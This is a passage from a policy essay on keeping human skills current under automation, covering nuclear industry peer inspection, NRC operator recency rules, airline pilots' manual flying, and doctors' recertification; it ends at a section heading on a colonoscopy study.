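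| September 1987 | The grade fell back to 5 | Chief executive |
| January 1988 | Pate sent his letter | All the directors, and he asked the company to inform NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

INPO increased the pressure on a company by telling more people. It first told the executives who ran the company, and eventually told the directors who could dismiss them, an insurer that could charge the company more, and co-owners with money at stake. These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, although INPO never imposed a fine and had almost no sanction other than information.

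It worked slowly because the executives didn't accept the diagnosis. In September 1987, the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultancy blamed the plant, not head office. The next day, the consultancy's president told Pate that the problems originated at head office, and that he had told the company so weeks before. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

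INPO also failed to discover the worst conduct, and it raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. In late 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. Inspectors are unlikely to see how a night crew normally behaves if the staff expect their visit.

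The company's own interviews with staff, which INPO had to press hard to see, contained more serious allegations. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there while the reactors were running. Others mentioned video games and rubber-band fights. The company had collected about seven inches of documents but, according to its lawyer, had written no analysis of them.

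Pate blamed head office more than the operators. Shift staff and the plant manager had lost their positions while nobody at corporate level appeared to have faced consequences, and he warned that operators across the country would see their colleagues as scapegoats. He also thought the recovery plan had too many independent checkers, who would undermine the managers responsible for the work. He suggested that resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. But those engineers exposed the problem after the managers had failed to act on it, so his example is a good argument for having some checkers outside the chain of command.

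Austin replied that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but he accepted that senior management was responsible. By then the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation, 12 of them as managers or supervisors. Austin and the chief executive both left in 1988, and the reactors did not restart until 1989.

INPO probably could not have achieved this without the NRC. Years of private warnings had not changed the company, and the directors' committee heard from Pate only after the NRC had closed the plant. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, praised INPO as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. But INPO has also had successes of its own. World Nuclear News reports that in INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had resolved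 specific safety problems.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. Ellis told the oil-spill commission that a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent in 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

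These figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility is a member, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. The NRC tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and owners also gained experience and replaced faulty equipment. Some poorly performing plants closed, which raised the industry average. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant can raise its output by postponing inspections.

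The strongest praise for INPO comes from its leaders and the executives who fund it. They know the system well, but they have an interest in showing that the industry can discipline itself. Researchers could test their claims by checking whether plants with poor grades later had more incidents, and whether plants improved faster after a bad grade than the NRC's findings would predict, but INPO keeps the grades confidential.

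### Davis-Besse and the cost of secrecy

In March 2002, workers found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, the plant where operators had made the mistake later repeated at Three Mile Island. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure by itself, to keep the coolant in.

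The corrosion developed over years, during which INPO would normally have visited several times, but neither its inspections nor the NRC's stopped it. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to follow up properly on earlier leaks, although INPO was founded partly to share such lessons.

Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse involved different failures. At Peach Bottom, INPO saw that standards were low but could not get the executives to raise them. Davis-Besse had a good reputation, but the damage there lay beneath deposits that staff had not fully cleaned away. Cox and colleagues' distinction between monitoring a resource's users and monitoring its condition helps explain the difference. Peers may be good at judging how people work and still miss problems with the equipment, especially if they share the plant's assumptions about what is normal.

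Secrecy may make this harder to correct. Confidential reports encourage staff to speak openly and let inspectors write bluntly, and Ellis includes confidentiality among the features that make INPO work. But unlike Valencia's water court, which sits in public, INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't challenge them. Pate's Peach Bottom letter was marked private and confidential, and a stamp on the surviving copy shows it was released under a freedom-of-information request.

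INPO's reports reach people with a reason to act on them, such as other chief executives and the insurer, so its inspectors are better placed than the guild inspectors Ogilvie described. But people who live near a reactor also have a great deal to lose, and INPO doesn't answer to them.

Ellis doubts that other industries could copy the arrangement. American nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect from one another. They had also been through the same crisis. Companies that compete for customers and guard their designs would probably be less willing to let a rival's staff watch them work.

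### The minimum number of shifts

INPO grades plants, while federal law sets requirements for each operator. Under the NRC's recency-of-practice rule, operators at power reactors must actively do the job they are licensed for during at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, or roughly one shift every two weeks.

An operator who falls short must stop operating until the plant certifies that their qualifications are current and that they have worked at least 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, including a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handover procedures. Operators of reactors that don't produce power, such as research reactors, need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours after a lapse.

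The minimum for power reactors is five 12-hour shifts a quarter, which someone who works regular shifts can easily meet. One control-room post, filled around the clock, provides about 182 of these shifts a quarter, enough to keep 36 people current. The rule mainly affects people such as managers and instructors, who may hold a licence but seldom use it. It ensures that they do not return to the controls without knowing the current state of the plant.

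Time at the controls is also a poor measure of the skill that matters most in an accident. A well-run reactor seldom does anything unexpected, so an operator could work hundreds of shifts without facing a loss of coolant. Bainbridge described this problem in automated plants. Hours can also be misleading because they don't show whether an operator was alert. The NRC published the rule in March 1987, six days before it shut Peach Bottom, and an attendance record would not have revealed that the operators there were asleep.

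Section 55.59 of the NRC's regulations requires operators to complete a continuing training programme lasting no more than two years. They must pass a written examination during the programme and an operating test every year. They must also practise handling abnormal events, usually on a simulator. They practise some events, including losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater, every year, and others every two years.

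Each requirement makes up for a weakness in the other. Regular shifts keep operators familiar with their own plant, including any equipment out of service or recently changed procedures. Simulators let them practise rare failures, and tests show whether they can still respond. This combination could also be a template for work people do with AI.

Employers can easily provide the shifts because they need people in the control room anyway, which resembles Lovett's "accidental alignment". An operator whose post disappeared would have nowhere to earn the required hours, even if they wanted to practise.

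### Part 53 and generally licensed operators

In March 2026, the NRC issued different rules for some new plants under Part 53, an optional framework designed mainly for advanced reactors. The framework took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

Under Part 53, some operators still hold an individual licence from the NRC. Others, called "generally licensed reactor operators", work under a general licence, which the regulations grant to anyone who meets certain conditions. These generally licensed operators can work only at "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants whose safety analysis does not depend on human action to limit the consequences of an accident.

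The table compares both kinds with operators at existing power plants. The Part 53 details come from the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* and *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*.

| | Existing plants | Part 53, individual licence | Part 53, general licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | No fixed number; the plant writes a proficiency programme and the NRC approves it | No fixed number; the plant writes a proficiency programme |
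| Return after a lapse | 40 supervised hours | Steps set out in the programme | Steps set out in the programme |
| Repeat testing | Operating test every year and a written examination within each two-year programme | Complete examination at least every 24 months | Complete examination at an "appropriate periodicity" set in an NRC-approved programme |
| Who can waive the initial examination | NRC | NRC | The plant, under its approved programme |

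Operators working under a general licence still have to train, handle the controls of the plant or a simulator, and pass examinations. The NRC must approve the training and examination programmes, and its representatives may attend the tests. As with individually licensed operators, anyone who fails a repeat examination must stop work until they have had any necessary extra training and passed another examination.

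The wording on recent practice differs slightly between the two groups. The plant's programme must "ensure" that individually licensed operators actively do the job as often as they need to remain proficient, while it must "allow" generally licensed operators to maintain their proficiency. The NRC must also approve the proficiency programme for individually licensed operators, but the corresponding paragraph for generally licensed operators doesn't mention approval.

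The general licence exists because these plants rely less on human action. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that they must meet the safety criteria without counting on anyone to respond to an accident. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) also describes plants that need no people to carry out core safety functions. If the safety analysis is right, an operator who has lost some skill is less dangerous there than at an older plant. But if the analysis has missed a way for the reactor to fail, operators may have to step in, and they may have had less practice.

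This reason does not explain why Part 53 also drops the fixed number of shifts for individually licensed operators, some of whom work at plants that depend on them in an accident. That change fits the broader aim of giving plants more flexibility. Under the new approach, a plant can match practice to the difficulty of its controls and could require more than five shifts. But without a fixed minimum that anyone can check against a roster, it takes expertise to judge whether a plant's proficiency programme is good enough, and comparing plants becomes harder.

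Part 53 also lets plants use safety analysis to decide how many licensed operators they need, as the law firm K&L Gates notes. A plant that justified a smaller control room crew would have fewer shifts to share among its operators. Its proficiency programme would then have to provide the practice that operators at older plants get from their regular shifts.

### Other changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has also been changing how it tests operators. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Proposes Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement* (2025) reports that NRC staff planned in 2025 to move operator licensing away from a region-based arrangement. By February 2026, the agency had procedures for using examiners efficiently across the country. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) explains that the agency had also moved questions on basic reactor theory into each plant's own written examination, and that it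 now grades mistakes in the operating test more closely according to their importance for safety. These changes save the time of examiners, whose expertise is scarce, and do not lower the required number of shifts.

In September 2026, the NRC proposed a larger revision of its reactor regulations, under an executive order to modernise them, which could affect operators at existing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes include more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. If this flexibility meant replacing the quarterly minimum with programmes written by each plant, the NRC would need a different justification from the one for the general licence, because existing reactors still rely on their operators to act in some accidents.

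## Airline pilots and the practice of manual flying

American airline pilots, like reactor operators, must have done their job recently to keep doing it. Pilots need a minimum number of recent takeoffs and landings, but an autopilot now flies most of the trip in between. A pilot can therefore meet the requirement while losing the ability to fly without automation, and simulator tests suggest that this happens.

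### Three landings in 90 days

Section 121.439 of the federal aviation regulations, set out in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, bars an airline from using a pilot who has not made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane during the previous 90 days. The pilot may make all of them in an approved full flight simulator, and so can meet the requirement without flying an aeroplane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, can relax the requirement for an airline that flies closely related types if the airline shows that this is equally safe.

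A pilot who falls short of the recency requirement must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, in the aeroplane or a simulator. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow an instrument approach in the poorest conditions the airline is allowed to land in, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, regaining currency in a simulator has always been a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights. Many domestic pilots had to do it during the pandemic.

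Regaining currency is harder than keeping it. This rule never requires a pilot who makes three ordinary landings every 90 days to handle an engine failure, although the airline's regular training and checks still apply.

The rule does not mention automation, so a pilot can let the autopilot fly nearly all of an approach and still count the landing. By contrast, a rule for smaller commercial operators, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, requires captains carrying passengers to have made their landings "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls". Pilots must fly part of each takeoff by hand because the FAA generally bars the autopilot below 500 feet, but a jet reaches that height in well under a minute. FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation for 90 per cent of flight time, according to an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA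 Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016).

A count of landings also doesn't measure the mental work of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or noticing that an instrument is wrong. This may be the bigger omission, because pilots have done worst at these tasks in tests.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots were very experienced, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, but only two said they ever practised with the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) all off. None ever practised navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along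 it.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. While arriving at the airport with the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed an assigned altitude on 5 of 48. With full automation the figures were 0 and 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pilots sometimes made more errors with partial automation than with none. After breaking off a landing, they missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32 when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 out of 32 when they used the basic instruments.

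The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. In another part of the test, they secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced faults.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Navigate to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
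| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid nearing a stall when all airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation without any of these errors. Most could still operate the old equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

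The instrument faults tested verification capacity directly, since the pilots had to catch an error without the system that usually catches it. All 16 remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. Pilots who said they practised such faults in training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines are drilling only a few familiar failures.

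Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates may lose the skill faster, though a correlation among 16 people cannot establish this. The pilots were volunteers, and the study can't show how much skill they had lost because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. They also had less help than on a real flight, because the researchers had told the copilot not to point out mistakes.

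### Recent practice counts for more than experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, asked whether recent practice or long experience better predicts how well pilots fly by hand. His 66 Boeing 737 pilots had just taken their regular licence check, and none had failed. They then flew a simulator approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Examiners rated 22 per cent of the pilots as tolerable but notably weaker than the rest.

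In the previous month these pilots had made an average of 25 flights but had flown only 3 approaches largely by hand, and some had flown none. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in that month held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44. Total flying hours did not predict performance. Ebbatson examined about 70 measures of performance, so a few would have appeared related to practice by chance. But 12 were related to recent manual approaches, compared with 6 for career hours in less automated aircraft. None of those 6 measured how accurately the pilot kept to the intended path or speed.

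The largest of these studies, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), tested 126 pilots from a European airline. The airline chose them at random, which avoids the risk that only confident pilots volunteer. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to follow the runway's guidance beams by hand in gusty wind and low cloud. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives details of the same pilots. The last column below multiplies their monthly landings by three.

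| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Landings in 90 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 48 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 50 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 11 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and whether a pilot flew long or short routes predicted accuracy better than anything else. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

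The American minimum for landings does not apply to this airline, but the average pilot in every group would have met it. Even the long-haul first officers landed more than twice as often as it requires. The number of landings therefore tracks something relevant to skill, but these pilots already flew worse while landing far more often than the American minimum.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper on what seems to be part of the same sample, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report that 7 of 27 long-haul captains strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. All the pilots had four simulator sessions a year, but these had not closed the gap.

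The main weakness of this research is that the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the A320 flown by the short-haul pilots. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the aircraft could still explain some of the difference between the groups. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting crews alternate between long and short routes. An airline that tried this could test the same pilots before and after, which would separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft better than comparing two fleets does.

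Different measures may explain why these results seem to conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that hand skills survive. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude, while the European researchers measured every small departure from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots may well be rusty enough to make small errors but still skilled enough to avoid large ones.

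### Advice from the regulator

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually in training and on ordinary flights. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the alert cited an increase in handling errors. Six months later an Asiana Airlines flight crashed short of the runway at San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the speed fall too low. That September a working group of government and industry experts also recommended more manual practice.

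In November 2013 the FAA published a binding rule requiring pilots to train in manually flown arrivals and departures, slow flight, stall recovery, and flying without reliable airspeed readings, a problem that most pilots in Casner and colleagues' study failed to handle. Airlines had about five years to comply. The rule covers only training and leaves everyday flying to each airline's policy.

The Office of Inspector General then visited nine airlines to see what had changed. It reported in 2016 that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually and had not checked whether its 2013 advice had made any difference. No industry-wide data supported the estimate that 90 per cent of flying was automated. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

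Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Evaluations did not make up for this lack of practice either. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during an evaluation, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

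Measuring how much pilots practise is better than asking them. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. According to the auditors' summary, 80 per cent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet average scores on the manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the FAA's standard of 4.

The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training. The FAA agreed and said its 2013 training rule already dealt with this. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

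The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), describes a good policy more fully. It recommends that every pilot be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually and that airlines identify suitable opportunities to do so on ordinary flights. But the guidance is not binding, and its general policy section sets no minimum amount of manual flying. The landing rule still did not mention automation in July 2026.

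Practice still varies between airlines. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines by the training consultant Sunjoo Advani. Thirty per cent of the airlines said they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines said they trained pilots to fly manually in simulators and on ordinary flights. The sample was small and the airlines were reporting on themselves, so these answers may be too favourable. Respondents disagreed about whether some manual practice should be compulsory.

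### Reports and flight recordings

American airlines already collect information that could show how much pilots fly by hand. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, a pilot who makes a mistake or notices a hazard can report it to a committee, usually with one member each from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not penalise the pilot for what it reveals. The protection does not cover crimes or intentional disregard for safety.

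Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses computers to search recordings from routine flights for moments when an aircraft went outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast. Airlines normally keep pilots' names out of the analysis, but a trusted intermediary, often from the union, can contact a crew to find out what happened. The FAA may not use recordings from an approved programme to punish the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

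Both programmes are forms of mutual monitoring, since pilots' representatives help to run them. They differ from Ostrom's Japanese villages, where a detective could demand a small payment for a first offence. The detective could see an intruder for himself, but a safety committee often learns of a mistake only because the pilot reports it, and even a small penalty could discourage such reports.

A report can explain what the pilot was thinking, which no recorder captures, but it covers only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Recordings also cover uneventful flights, and they show when the autopilot was on and how the pilot moved the controls. An airline could therefore use them to measure how much its pilots practice manual flying, as the two airlines in the audit used them to measure autopilot use.

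Recordings may also show how well pilots fly. Ebbatson combined four measures from simulator data, in the format that aircraft recorders use, into a formula that agreed with examiners' verdicts about 90 per cent of the time and identified 75 per cent of the weaker pilots. He tested the formula on the same flights he had used to build it, which tends to overstate accuracy, and had not tried it on real aircraft. Halldale reports that in one airline's data, 25 to 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their landings were not necessarily bad enough to attract attention, so checking only for exceeded limits could have missed the problem.

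Anonymity makes it harder to use these recordings for a recency rule. An airline's average amount of manual flying could look adequate even if some of its pilots never flew by hand, but finding those pilots would require the names that the programme keeps confidential. One compromise would be to give each pilot a private count of manual approaches and tell the regulator only the share of pilots who fell below a minimum.

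Monitoring can also discourage the practice it is supposed to protect. In Advani's survey of training managers and chief pilots, one respondent described pilots as afraid that flying by hand would take them outside the limits and make them look like "the bad guys" in the data. Years earlier, pilots had told Ebbatson that manual flying was a "catch 22" because they risked straying outside the limits if they switched the automation off and losing their skills if they left it on. Protection from legal punishment does not remove this fear, because a pilot may still worry about what colleagues and managers think. The monitors are most likely to notice the pilots who are keeping their skills up, whereas monitors in a fishery look for people who take too much.

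### Why an airline might limit manual flying

Manual flying practice has immediate disadvantages for an airline. The crew has more to do, the flight may be less precise, and a clumsy landing can damage the aircraft. In some high-altitude airspace, where aircraft fly close together, crews must use the autopilot to maintain separation. By 2016 the FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 arrival, departure and approach procedures that rely on automation.

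The benefit of manual flying practice comes later, if the automation fails, and the airline receives only part of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one more hand-flown approach costs an airline 10 and reduces the expected harm from future failures by 16. If the airline would bear only 8 of that harm, and passengers and other airlines the rest, it loses 2 by allowing the approach, even though everyone together gains 6. An airline that limits manual flying and later hires pilots who kept in practice elsewhere also free rides on their former employers.

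More reliable automation makes a ban on manual flying easier for an airline to defend, since a failure becomes less likely on any given flight. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a better automated checker may sensibly invest less in human skill and then perform worse when the checker fails. Bainbridge had earlier seen the same danger in industrial plants. So a ban is not necessarily careless, and some limits are sensible because pilots practise with passengers on board. But an airline that counts only its own costs will probably allow too little manual flying.

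A compulsory minimum of manual flying would stop airlines from leaving the practice to one another. The rule would have to let pilots choose suitable conditions, or they might fly by hand in bad weather to meet a quota. Simulators avoid the risk to passengers, but Advani considers them too forgiving to replace real flying, with its fatigue, traffic and surprises.

The skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest may be the easiest to practise on the ground. They cite evidence that even computer-based simulators can help pilots maintain their navigation and fault-finding skills, which depend less on the feel of the controls. The exercises would need to vary, because in another NASA study, which the auditors summarise, pilots who had learned to handle scripted emergencies did not always respond well when the same kinds of event came without warning.

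## Doctors, proof of recent practice and AI assistance

Doctors also have to show that they are keeping up their skills. Australia counts the hours they have worked, Britain relies on yearly appraisals and feedback from colleagues, and specialty boards in the United States set tests. These systems predate AI that helps doctors look for disease, so they do not distinguish a doctor's unaided skill from performance with software. A Polish study of colonoscopies suggests that unaided skill can decline within months of doctors starting to use AI, although studies in Norway and Japan did not find the same loss.

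### Australia's minimum hours

An Australian doctor must work at least 152 hours in a year, or 456 hours over three years, to stay registered without further conditions. The Medical Board of Australia's *FAQ* on this recency-of-practice rule, which took effect in October 2016, explains that 152 hours is four 38-hour weeks. No more than 38 hours count in any one week. When they renew their registration, doctors declare whether they have met the standard. The Board audits some of them and asks for evidence such as a diary, billing records or a letter from an employer.

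The Australian requirement is low compared with the one for American reactor operators, who need at least 56 hours at the controls every quarter, or 224 a year. The Australian rule also counts work that involves no patients, including teaching, research and administration. A surgeon who becomes an administrator can keep specialist registration, although returning to surgery would change their scope of practice and might require retraining. The hours therefore show that someone has stayed active in a medical role, but not that they have recently done any particular procedure.

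The requirements for returning to practice depend on how long a doctor has been away. An experienced doctor who has been off the register, or registered as non-practising, for up to a year can simply return. After one to three years, the doctor must first complete a year's worth of continuing education. After more than three years, the Board must approve a re-entry plan. Doctors who stay registered but miss the minimum must explain their circumstances to the Board, which decides whether they can continue and on what terms. These requirements increase in steps, like graduated sanctions, but they are meant to restore skill rather than punish.

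The Medical Board of Australia is revising the rule. Its *Have your say on the review of the Recency of practice* (2025) proposed 150 hours of practice in a year or 450 over three, to match other health professions. O'Rourke reports in *Board proposes new test for doctors returning to practice* (2026) that the draft would also replace the formal re-entry plan with a case-by-case decision, which could involve supervised practice or an assessment of competence. Health ministers must approve any new standard.

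Nobody knows whether 150 hours is the right number. A systematic review by the national agency that works with the Board found that there is "not good evidence about the amount of practice required to maintain competence". Regulators elsewhere have chosen very different figures. British Columbia, for example, requires 960 hours over three years, more than twice the Australian minimum.

### Appraisal in Britain

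The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and licenses British doctors, introduced a system called revalidation in December 2012. Doctors have an appraisal every year, usually with another doctor, and bring records of their continuing education, efforts to improve their work, serious incidents and complaints. They also collect questionnaires from patients and colleagues at least once in each five-year cycle. Revalidation sets no national minimum of clinical hours.

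At the end of the cycle, a senior doctor called the responsible officer, often the hospital's medical director, makes a recommendation to the GMC. The officer can recommend renewing the licence, ask for more time, or report that the doctor has not taken part. Extra time is not a penalty, and the doctor keeps working. The GMC can withdraw the licence of a doctor who refuses to take part, and the doctor can appeal. If there are signs that a doctor is unsafe, the employer can refer the doctor to the GMC without waiting for the cycle to end. The case may lead to a warning, conditions on the doctor's practice, suspension or removal from the register.

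Colleagues' feedback is a form of mutual monitoring, and it can reveal problems that counting hours would miss, such as a surgeon who ignores the nurses. But doctors generally nominate the colleagues who rate them. Campbell and colleagues studied the feedback questionnaires and reported in the *BMJ* (2011) that most ratings were very favourable.

Evaluations of revalidation have found more effect on hospitals' procedures than on doctors' work. Keith Pearson's review for the GMC, *Taking Revalidation Forward* (2017), concluded that revalidation had made annual appraisal routine. The UMbRELLA research collaboration surveyed more than 26,000 doctors and, by their own accounts, fewer than half had changed anything in their practice, behaviour or learning as a result of their latest appraisal. Because the GMC brought every licensed doctor into the system within a few years, researchers had no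 lasting comparison group to show whether patients became safer.

### Recertification in the United States

American doctors get their licences from state medical boards, which mostly ask for continuing education. Specialty certification is separate and legally voluntary, but many hospitals and insurers require it. Private boards grant it, and the largest is the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). The ABIM issued lifetime certificates until 1990, when it began issuing ones that expired after ten years.

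Internists can renew their ABIM certification by taking a long examination every ten years or, since 2022, by answering 30 questions every quarter for five years. They can look things up for the quarterly questions but may not ask another person. A doctor who fails normally has one more year to pass before the certificate lapses. ABIM publishes each doctor's status, and a hospital that requires certification may stop a doctor whose certificate has lapsed from treating patients there, even though the doctor still has a licence.

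| | Australia | Britain | United States (internal medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Medical Board, with ministers' approval | GMC, under national law | A private board; hospitals and insurers decide whether to require it |
| What it measures | Hours of work in a medical role | Records of practice, and patients' and colleagues' opinions | Medical knowledge and continuing education |
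| Who checks | Doctors declare their own hours, and the Board audits some | An appraiser and a responsible officer | The board marks the test |
| First step for those who fall short | Explain the gap, then further education if needed | More time | A further year to pass |
| Most serious step | The Board refuses registration | The GMC withdraws the licence | The certificate lapses, and the doctor may lose hospital or insurance work |

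### Evidence on recertification

ABIM's 1990 policy change created a natural experiment, because doctors certified just before it never had to recertify, while those certified just after it had to. *JAMA* published two studies of the change in December 2014.

Hayes and colleagues compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime ones, who together cared for 68,213 patients at four medical centres for military veterans. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of primary care, such as controlling blood pressure and screening for cancer. But the veterans' system prompts doctors to carry out routine checks like these, so an out-of-date doctor might do as well on them as anyone else.

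Gray and colleagues used Medicare records for about 154,000 older patients to compare 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The requirement made no difference to hospital admissions of the kind that good outpatient care can often prevent. Costs grew less for the patients of doctors who had to recertify, by $167 per patient a year, or about 2.5 per cent. Several of the researchers worked for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which had an interest in a favourable result, though the published findings were mostly neutral.

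Later studies were more favorable to certification. Gray and colleagues (2018) followed internists first certified in 1991 and found that those who had kept their certificates did somewhat better on several routine measures, such as regular blood tests for people with diabetes. McDonald and colleagues (2018) found that internists who did not pass the recertification examination within ten years were about twice as likely to be disciplined by a state medical board as those who did. But conscientious doctors may be more likely to renew their certificates and also to look after their patients well. The 2014 studies, which avoided this problem by grouping doctors by the date of their first certificate, found little benefit.

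The recertification examination seems to measure something that matters. Gray and colleagues (2021) compared internists' scores on its diagnostic questions, which they had answered without reference material, with outcomes for patients who came in with problems that doctors often misdiagnose. For every 1,000 visits, there were about three fewer deaths among patients of doctors in the top third than among patients of those in the bottom third. This doesn't prove that making doctors sit the examination improves their diagnoses, but it is some reason to value a test of what a doctor knows unaided. The quarterly questions, which allow doctors to look things up, measure a different ability, which may be closer to what a doctor needs in an ordinary clinic but is a weaker guide to how the doctor would cope if the software failed.

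### The revolt against ABIM

In 2014 ABIM replaced its ten-yearly requirement with a continuous one, which included exercises for doctors to assess their own practice. Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist in California, started a petition against the changes, and it gathered more than 19,000 signatures. In early 2015 he and others set up a rival, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons. It accepts doctors who have been certified once by an established board, and requires continuing education but no further exams. Weeks later ABIM admitted that it had got the programme wrong, suspended the practice assessments and froze its fees.

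Much of the anger was about cost. Sandhu and colleagues (2015) estimated that an internist would spend an average of $23,607 over ten years on ABIM's programme, 90 per cent of it in the value of the doctor's time. Any benefit would go mostly to patients and to the hospitals and insurers that use the certificate to screen doctors. In Britain the health service pays for much of the appraisal system, and British doctors have complained about paperwork but have not organised anything comparable.

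The other grievance was about who made the rules. Most of ABIM's directors are doctors, but they choose their own successors instead of being elected by the doctors who hold its certificates. This fits poorly with Ostrom's principle of collective choice. Older doctors with lifetime certificates could stay certified without recertifying, much as guild masters had excused their own sons from an apprenticeship. This weakened the claim that recertification protected patients, since the exempt doctors had been out of training longest.

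Doctors had no vote, so they turned to others who had power over the board. Several states passed laws limiting the use of recertification as a condition for a licence or a hospital post. A group of internists also brought an antitrust case against ABIM, but the courts dismissed it. Some of what the doctors won was reasonable, including the option of taking frequent short tests instead of a single long one. But giving members more control can lower the standard. A rival board that requires no examination is attractive to doctors, but the lack of an examination leaves hospitals with less information about them. A profession that tried to introduce tests without AI assistance would probably meet the same objections. It would have a better chance of success if practitioners helped design the tests and employers paid for the time.

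### The Polish colonoscopy study

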